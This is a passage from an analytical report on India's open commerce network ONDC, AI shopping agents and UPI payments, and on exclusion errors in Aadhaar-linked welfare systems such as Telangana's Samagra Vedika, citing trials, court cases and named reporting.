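Business Today concludes that subsidies drove the early growth, while a former ONDC executive told ThePrint that lower incentives did not cause the decline. The timing mostly supports Business Today's conclusion. The peak came after the first cuts, but it also came just before Diwali, when people shop more anyway.

Poor customer service was another problem. In a LocalCircles survey, 35% of users complained of it, down from 44% a year earlier, while 62% said they got better value than on other platforms. Good service is harder to provide on a network than on a single platform because the app, the shop and the courier may be separate companies, and each can blame the others for a late parcel. An AI agent could contact all three on the customer's behalf but could not force any of them to pay a refund.

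Since then, much of the growth has come from public transport. Angel One's *ONDC Crosses 450 Million Transactions* reports more than 300,000 metro and bus tickets a day, and ONDC gives 375,000 for June 2026. By September there were over 500,000 journeys a day, according to Orissa Diary's *Delhi CM highlights ONDC-enabled metro, bus ticketing* (2026). That is about 15 million a month, not far below the previous year's monthly average for the whole network. A metro ticket needs no stock, delivery or return, and Business Standard made the same point about rides in 2025. ONDC has therefore grown fastest in the simplest purchases, where an agent has the least complexity to remove.

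Private companies meanwhile built a much bigger business in fast delivery. Makhana Mornings' *Diwali 2026* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Redseer that seven apps took 44 million orders in three days that November, more than twice ONDC's monthly average. ONDC planned to respond with NearU, a pilot in Delhi in December. When a buyer orders a phone, for example, the network broadcasts the order to shops within four or five kilometres, and any shop with one in stock can supply it, ideally within four hours. The private apps deliver in 10 to 20 minutes but must stock their own warehouses, according to Business Standard's *ONDC takes on quick commerce with NearU* (2026). NearU suits AI agents well because one request reaches every nearby shop.

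### Can agents make a small firm compete like a large one?

In September 2026 Nilekani added AI agents to his case for small firms. He told the Global Fintech Fest that a small business could have "a 24/7 agent" and that technology should let it "participate as if it's a large business", according to IANS's *India should create millions of small businesses to "AI-proof" jobs* (2026).

ONDC's experience with farmers and artisans supports part of this. Its annual review says that these sellers are new to e-commerce and need help with pricing, product listings and finding customers. An agent could do much of that work, at any hour and in the seller's language. But the sellers also need packaging and transport. Delivery workers often refused to travel a long way to collect one packet, so ONDC had rural producers store their goods in India Post warehouses, which an agent cannot replace. Large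 firms can use agents too, and they also have bulk discounts and known brands.

The claim looks stronger when the small firm is the buyer. ONDC's DigiDukaan service lets corner shops see offers from many brands and distributors and order stock in one place. It had connected more than 21,000 retailers by September 2026, up from 12,000 a quarter earlier, according to IANS's *ONDC 'DigiDukaan' to empower kirana retailers via digital procurement, supply chain efficiency* (2026). An agent could compare those offers every night, giving a shopkeeper the kind of help that a supermarket chain gets from its purchasing department.

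### Namma Yatri and the flat fee

Namma Yatri, the network with the clearest benefit for small traders, runs on a simple app. It started with auto-rickshaws in Bengaluru and charges drivers a flat daily fee instead of a commission. Nair puts the fee at a quarter to a third of a dollar, or roughly 22 to 30 rupees. On 1,000 rupees in fares, a 20% commission would be 200 rupees.

Nair says that drivers asked him for it. They wanted to set their own prices and did not know whether Uber was their boss or their partner. An earlier Beckn network in Kochi, Kerala, had not grown as much as he hoped, perhaps because its organisers put too much effort into governing it. Shrivastava and Damle call the Kochi network a success, but Nair did not agree, even though he had every reason to.

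He credits the model with about half a million drivers. Namma Yatri carried 3.94 million rides in June 2024, according to IndBiz. By April 2025, monthly orders in ONDC's whole mobility category, which also includes metro tickets and other apps, had reached 9.4 million. Even if all of those were Namma Yatri rides, half a million drivers would have averaged fewer than 20 each that month, so many must use the app only occasionally. IndBiz also reports that ONDC's mobility orders stagnated in early 2024 partly because Ola and Uber began experimenting with their own subscriptions. Drivers on rival apps may therefore have gained from Namma Yatri even as its growth slowed.

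### Who controls an open network?

Nair argues that an open protocol leaves "no surface area for a takeover". His main example is UPI, where he says a hundred other apps would take Google's place if it left.

UPI's record supports him on ownership but not on concentration. In 2025 PhonePe, which Walmart controls, handled a little under half of UPI payments, and Google Pay a little over a third. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), the bank-owned company that runs UPI, announced a cap of 30% per app in 2020. It later moved the deadline for existing apps from the end of 2022 to the end of 2024, and then to the end of 2026. The cap is awkward to enforce because the apps are popular. If an app with 46% of payments froze its volume while UPI kept growing at 21% a year, it would still need more than two years to fall below 30%, and it would have to turn customers away to comply any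 faster.

Nair is right that neither company can close UPI to the others. The money stays in the customer's bank, and a dissatisfied user can install another app in minutes. But most people haven't switched, and in practice two companies decide what most UPI users see.

The same concentration would matter more for AI agents, because a shopping agent helps to choose the shop, whereas a payment app sends money to a shop the customer has already chosen. If two agents handled four-fifths of purchases on an open network, sellers would depend on how those agents ranked them, much as they now depend on a marketplace's search results. UPI has an operator that can announce a cap, but Nair says four or five people currently govern Beckn, so a cap on agents would have to come from the company running a particular network, such as ONDC, or from a regulator.

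### Agents that can pay

In October 2025 NPCI, the payments company Razorpay and OpenAI announced a pilot in which people could shop and pay over UPI inside ChatGPT. The online grocer BigBasket was among the first merchants. Two UPI features suit such agents because the customer consents before the purchase and a limit caps the loss from a mistake. With Reserve Pay, a customer sets aside a sum for a merchant and approves it once with a PIN, and the merchant can then take several payments from it. With UPI Circle, an account holder lets someone else pay from the account. When NPCI introduced UPI Circle in 2024, the limits were 5,000 rupees a payment and 15,000 rupees a month.

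Liability is less clear. Under rules that India's central bank issued in 2017, customers lose nothing if the bank was at fault, or if an outsider caused the breach and they report it within three working days. If they were careless, for example by sharing a PIN, they bear the loss until they report it. An agent's mistake, such as ordering ten kilos when the customer said two, fits none of these cases well, because the customer authorised the agent and nobody committed fraud, but the order was not what the customer asked for.

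The ChatGPT pilot used UPI and did not need Beckn or ONDC. It is good evidence for Nilekani's view that agents can build on India's payment system, but it does little to show that they need an open network for the rest of the purchase.

Elsewhere, AI agents already make many payments. In October 2026, the magazine that published Calviño's article reported that the analytics company Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million blockchain payments by AI agents through x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The total doesn't show how many people were shopping, since software can make many tiny payments to other software. The magazine also reported that Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, had opened its catalogue of more than a billion products to any compatible shopping agent.

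### Beckn and the American protocols

Nair names three protocols from American companies as signs of a coming contest. Only the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, is a direct rival to Beckn, because it lets a buyer complete a purchase from a merchant inside an AI app. The other two do not set out the terms of a sale. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an AI model to outside tools and data, so an agent could use it to reach a Beckn network. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different makers pass tasks to one another.

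Nair argues for a neutral protocol because people will let agents spend money only if they trust the system underneath, just as drivers go faster because cars have brakes. He worries that AI companies will use their protocols to serve their own interests, and that commerce will end up on a few platforms, as it did on the internet. A seller on a neutral network could at least change apps without losing access to buyers.

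Nair says that no protocol is perfect and that what matters is practical adoption at scale. That test supports the case for the large platforms, because OpenAI already has the users and Shopify has the products. Merchants will adopt whichever protocol brings in orders, and customers are unlikely to know which one the agent used. Nair thought that 300 million transactions would make Beckn hard to circumvent, but ONDC's total now includes a great many metro tickets, which are of little use to an agent shopping for goods. Beckn's chances seem better where no large platform has a catalogue to offer, as with farm services or spare solar power, and where a government can decide which protocol its own services use.

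Several of the people making these arguments have a stake in the outcome. Nilekani co-founded Networks for Humanity, a foundation that develops Beckn networks and the Finternet, a system for turning assets into digital tokens that people can trade. In his September speech, he recommended both agents and such tokens to small businesses. In 2025, Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, announced a $10 million grant to the foundation, and Manyika described it in his opening remarks to the February panel.

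Google also has commercial reasons to favor open networks. It sells AI models and cloud computing, and it runs one of the two dominant UPI apps. With Beckn Labs, which Nair heads, it released Beckn Onix, free software meant to cut network setup time from months to 45 minutes. Onix works with any AI model but comes with Google's own tools for building agents, according to ChannelDrive's *Beckn Labs, Google Partner to Drive Adoption of Open Networks*. The article says that the farm network in Uttar Pradesh had engaged over 12,800 farmers and raised their profits, but gives no profit figures.

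ONDC's position has changed as well. In October 2025 Nair said that the network "couldn't take money from Amazon and Uber". By June 2026 Uber had announced a strategic investment in it, according to IANS's *Leverage open digital networks to transform retail, distribution ecosystems* (2026). Uber now has a stake in the network that Namma Yatri's drivers joined as an alternative to Uber, though the investment does not give it control of the protocol. Banks, stock exchanges and other Indian institutions also own shares.

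## Exclusion, consent and control in services tied to digital identity

Mistakes about who someone is, or whether they qualify, do more harm in welfare than in trade, because a family that depends on government rice cannot switch providers the way a shopkeeper can switch commerce apps. Many Indian benefits now require Aadhaar, and some states also use algorithms to judge who is eligible.

### Fingerprints at the ration shop

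India promises subsidised grain to about two-thirds of its population. Licensed dealers distribute it, and some illegally sell part of it at the market price. In 2016 the state of Jharkhand began giving dealers fingerprint readers, so that a family could collect its ration only after a member's print matched an Aadhaar record.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this change in areas with about 15 million recipients. A lottery decided which sub-districts got the readers first, and the others were the comparison group. The researchers measured leakage as the gap between the amount of grain the government sent out and the amount households told surveyors they had received.

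The fingerprint readers alone did not measurably reduce leakage. A fingerprint confirms that the right person came to the shop, but the dealer can still hand over four kilos and record five. The readers also slightly raised the cost of collecting a ration, and people who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits on average.

In 2017 the state also began cutting its deliveries to dealers by the amount of grain that electronic records showed they should still have in stock. Leakage fell a great deal, but some dealers had already sold that grain, so families also received less, and the state soon dropped the policy. The evidence for this second stage is weaker because it rests more on the timing of the change than on the lottery. Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to their benefits at some point over the whole period.

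In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Drèze and his co-authors object that the researchers' public summaries were misleading, and that such a short episode hardly changes a diagnosis of "pain without gain". The researchers defended their reading. The two sides disagree less over the fingerprint readers than over how much credit Aadhaar deserves for the later fall in leakage. A policy that the state could not sustain does little to recommend Aadhaar, though the episode did show that transaction records can expose dealers.

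### Where Aadhaar has helped

The best evidence of gains comes from cooking gas. Households used to buy gas at a subsidised price, about 60% below what businesses paid, so diverting cylinders to restaurants was profitable. From September 2013, households in some districts paid the full price, and the government sent the subsidy to their bank accounts after a one-time Aadhaar check. Barnwal's *Curbing leakage in public programmes* compares these districts with others due to join later. Household purchases fell by 11% to 14%, which suggests that many had been fake. When the government abruptly ended the scheme in early 2014, purchases recovered and the black-market price fell by up to 19%, as diverted cylinders came back on sale.

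This reform removed the dealer's reason to cheat and checked each person's identity only once. Its users were mostly urban and had middle or high incomes, so a failed check was unlikely to leave anyone hungry. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022), in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India’s Welfare Programs*, call the evidence of reduced leakage compelling, but they cannot rule out that some genuine households lost their subsidy.

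Advocates of Aadhaar often cite a large randomised trial in Andhra Pradesh that had little to do with it. In the trial, biometric smartcards for pensions and public-works wages cut payment delays by 29% and leakage by 41%, or 12.7 percentage points. The cards used a separate state database, and local officials could vouch for people when the technology failed. IANS's *India’s Aadhaar-linked payments cut welfare leakage by 12.7 pc* covers a consultancy report that attributes the 12.7 figure to Aadhaar. According to that report, evidence from three states, including Jharkhand, showed better delivery without excluding genuine recipients, but the Jharkhand trial found the opposite.

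In a large 2019 survey that Muralidharan and colleagues review, Aadhaar problems excluded fewer people from rations (1.5%) than other problems did (3.2%). Even among people who had lost a service because of Aadhaar, 67% said they were satisfied with Aadhaar. But 1.5% of the 330 million people who regularly used Aadhaar for rations is about five million, and homeless people were among the most likely to be excluded.

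### How Samagra Vedika judges eligibility

Aadhaar can confirm a person's identity, but not that they are poor. To check whether people are poor, the southern state of Telangana uses Samagra Vedika, a system that links records from as many as 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. The state's police first used it to profile people of interest. In 2016 the state piloted it in the food programme, where a family is ineligible if it owns a car, runs a shop or has a member in a regular job.

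The databases have no common identifier, and clerks spell the same name in many ways. The software therefore has to estimate which records belong to the same person, a task called entity resolution. Amnesty International (2024) describes the usual steps:

1. The software cleans the records and sorts them into groups that might match, so that it does not have to compare every record with every other.
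2. It scores each pair within a group for similarity. Telangana appears to use name and address along with date of birth, phone number and father's name.
3. It links the pairs that score above a chosen threshold and gathers them into a single profile.

The threshold for matching records matters most. Suppose two records for men with similar names in the same city score 0.85 out of 1. The software treats them as one man if the threshold is 0.8 and as two men if it is 0.9. A low threshold catches more families who hide a car, but it also assigns more cars to people who have never owned one. Amnesty International argues that governments are tempted to set it low because they must justify the system's cost by finding fraud. That is plausible, but nobody outside the government and its supplier, Posidex Technologies, knows where Telangana set it. Amnesty spent a year trying to audit Posidex's general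 matching product with invented records, but gave up because access cost too much.

### Bismillah Bee's car

Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) recounts the case of Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living. In 2021, officials rejected her family's application for a food card because Samagra Vedika had matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. With help from a charity, she traced the car's registration number to its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong but rejected her again, falsely claiming that her family earned too much.

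The rules allowed officials to overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but officials often followed it even when a family had proof. This was probably because they had to defend a decision to overrule the software, but not a decision to follow it.

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019, and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. In April 2022, in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors*, the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in the field and to consider cardholders' complaints without undue delay. The judges remarked that the state should have been more cautious, according to The News Minute's *Should be cautious*. By July the state had processed 205,734 of 491,899 requests for review and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. The approvals cover nearly 50,000 people, at about three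 people per card.

The Pulitzer Center article treats 7.5% as a minimum error rate for cancelled cards, but the true rate could be lower or higher. The figure covers only families who asked for a review, and they were probably more likely than others to have a good case. Some cancellations also date from before the algorithm. On the other hand, the figure leaves out families who had moved away or never heard about the review, and the officials who judged the requests had often trusted the software before. The state says it assigns a house or vehicle to the wrong person less than 5% of the time and has fixed most of these errors. Even so, 5% of 1.86 million cards would be 93,000 families.

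Jayesh Ranjan, the state's senior IT official, defended the system, saying that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that tests by several departments had found very high accuracy. His first point is fair, because a local official can also wrongly turn a family away, perhaps for not paying a bribe, but the family could at least argue with that official. The state has not published the tests.

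In November 2023 Telangana's High Court found another woman, Maher Bee, eligible for a ration card whenever the state next issued them. The software had also recorded her family as owning a car, although polio had left her husband unable to drive. When a new government invited applications, it used the same technology, according to The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). It has since issued many new cards, and in July 2025 it expected the programme to cover nearly 85% of the population, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana*. This figure does not show how many wrongly excluded families got their cards back, or whether anyone compensated them for the years of rice they missed.

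Haryana has had the same problem as Telangana. The Reporters' Collective found that the state's family database listed thousands of living people as dead, and they lost their pensions.

### Linked records and AI services

Nilekani wants AI services to draw on the records that public systems hold, as the PM-Kisan chatbot already does. If those records are wrong, the service can give a wrong answer. If Bismillah Bee had asked a voice assistant about her ration, and it had looked her up in Samagra Vedika, it would have told her in fluent Urdu that she was ineligible because her family owned a car. She would not have needed help to read the answer, but she would still have been wrongly denied rice.

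A well-designed assistant could have done better by immediately giving her the registration number that she needed a charity to find, and by filing her appeal. This would be a real gain for people who cannot read. It would work only if the state let the assistant see the reason for a decision and made an official responsible for correcting mistakes, and neither condition depends on the quality of the AI model.

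More use of Aadhaar might have prevented the mistake. The two men had different numbers, so if the vehicle registry and the food programme had both recorded them reliably, the software would not have had to rely on names. But using the same number in every database also makes it much easier to assemble a profile of anyone, which worsens the privacy problem unless each database can confirm a single fact, such as whether someone owns a car, without releasing the rest of its records.

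### What the Account Aggregator controls

The IMF essay's claim that the Account Aggregator keeps "the data" under citizens' control is far too broad. The system covers only financial records, such as bank accounts, investments, insurance and pensions. It does not govern Aadhaar checks, vehicle registrations, ration cards or health records. None of the data that led to Bismillah Bee losing her ration needed to pass through it.

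The design is good within finance. A request must specify which data the lender wants, for what purpose and for how long. The aggregator passes on encrypted data that it cannot read, and the customer can withdraw consent. Once a lender has a copy, though, the customer depends on the lender to delete it on time.

Consent is harder for people who cannot read, because the request is normally text on a phone. A relative, shopkeeper or loan agent may end up explaining it and pressing the button for them. Nilekani and Bhojwani want AI to end this dependence on helpers. A voice assistant could read the terms aloud and check that the person has understood them, though it should not belong to the lender that wants the data. Even then, a person who urgently needs a loan will find it hard to refuse.

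Consent to one use of Aadhaar can be misused for another. In 2017, agents for the mobile company Airtel took customers' fingerprints to issue SIM cards and used the same check to open bank accounts the customers had not agreed to. The government sends subsidies to whichever account was most recently linked to a person's Aadhaar number, so about 1.9 billion rupees of cooking-gas subsidies went into more than three million of these accounts, according to Banerjee (2026), in *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*. The identity authority suspended Airtel's licence to make the checks, and regulators fined its bank.

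### What the law requires of the state

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, but its main duties do not take full effect until May 2027, according to ComplianceHub's *1.4 billion people, one database*. Under the Act, a company that relies on consent must offer its notice in English or any of 22 Indian languages, which helps people who read Tamil but not English. The Act does not require anyone to read the notice aloud to people who cannot read.

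The Act places fewer limits on the state. A government body can use personal data to provide a benefit without asking for consent if the person has already consented to such use for another benefit, or if the data are already in an official database that the central government has designated. It must make reasonable efforts to keep the data accurate, inform the person and name someone who can answer questions. But the rights to see and correct data mostly depend on consent, so they may not cover a car record that a state matched to a ration card on its own initiative. The central government can also exempt agencies entirely on grounds such as security and public order.

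Until these duties apply, people like Bismillah Bee have to rely largely on the courts. The lawyers in the Telangana case invoked the 2017 judgment in which the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. That argument can work, but Bee, who peels garlic for a living, needs the help of a charity and a senior advocate to make it.

### The critics and the designers

The computer scientist Subhashis Banerjee makes the strongest privacy argument. He accepts digital identity but objects to using one permanent number everywhere, because any two organisations that hold it can combine their records without breaking into Aadhaar. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud similarly called the number "a bridge across data silos" in his 2018 dissent from the Supreme Court's decision to uphold Aadhaar. Banerjee would give each organisation a different token for the same person, like using a different password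 for every website. A token for SIM cards could not have been used to open a bank account. Tokens would not have stopped Samagra Vedika, however, because it links people by name and address.

Preeti Mudliar, who studies how people deal with Aadhaar, points to the private burdens it places on citizens, which governments overlook when they praise its efficiency. An essay in The India Forum (2025) argues that the state has shifted from guaranteeing citizens' rights to building platforms and managing data, which has brought measurable efficiencies but also new forms of exclusion. Amnesty International adds that private suppliers make important decisions, such as where to set a threshold, without public scrutiny. Telangana refused to release Samagra Vedika's source code, saying that Posidex had rights over it. Amnesty's point seems to me the critics' best, because a family cannot challenge a rule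 that the state cannot or will not explain.

Supporters of DPI reply that good design gives people more control than they had before. Siddharth Tiwari, Frank Packer and Rahul Matthan argue in Finance & Development (2023) that India's systems return to people control over their own data. Their case is good for bank statements, since borrowers used to hand over paper copies and had no say in what happened to them. The case is much weaker for welfare records, which the state can link without asking people first.

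Sujith Nair, the co-creator of Beckn, offers a different defence, that governance should follow adoption because people who start by writing rules may end up with a well-governed network that nobody uses. This makes sense for auto-rickshaws, where drivers and passengers who dislike the arrangements can leave. It does not apply to food rations, because the state decides on adoption and recipients cannot opt out without losing the benefit. Telangana began using the system in 2016, and a court ordered field checks only six years later. Compulsory systems need at least an appeals process from the first day.

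Muralidharan and colleagues propose remedies that both sides should be able to accept. They want offline alternatives for when authentication fails, and quick surveys of recipients to detect exclusion while officials can still fix it. They also want governments to use Aadhaar to improve people's experience before trying to save money with it.

### Nilekani on AI risk and regulation

Nilekani mostly discusses AI risk as a matter of how organisations use the technology. He warns about hype and calls for safe and responsible use. His advice to start with narrow uses is sensible, but it would not have protected anyone in Telangana. Samagra Vedika, the system used there, has a narrow use, and it did harm because officials trusted its output and families had no good way to contest it.

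At the Bloomberg forum in October 2026, Nilekani said that nobody can "bottle" AI, and added that many more chips will come, as IANS reported. If he is right, restricting access to models or chips will not contain AI for long, and governments will have to concentrate on how people use it, though he did not state that conclusion himself. The many competing suppliers he expects would also do little for a ration applicant, who has to accept whichever system the state has bought.

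At the same event he used the phrase "disaster marketing" to dismiss predictions of doom for IT companies such as Infosys, which he expects to get more work from AI. He has said little about catastrophic risks from AI, such as people losing control of very capable systems or using them to make weapons.
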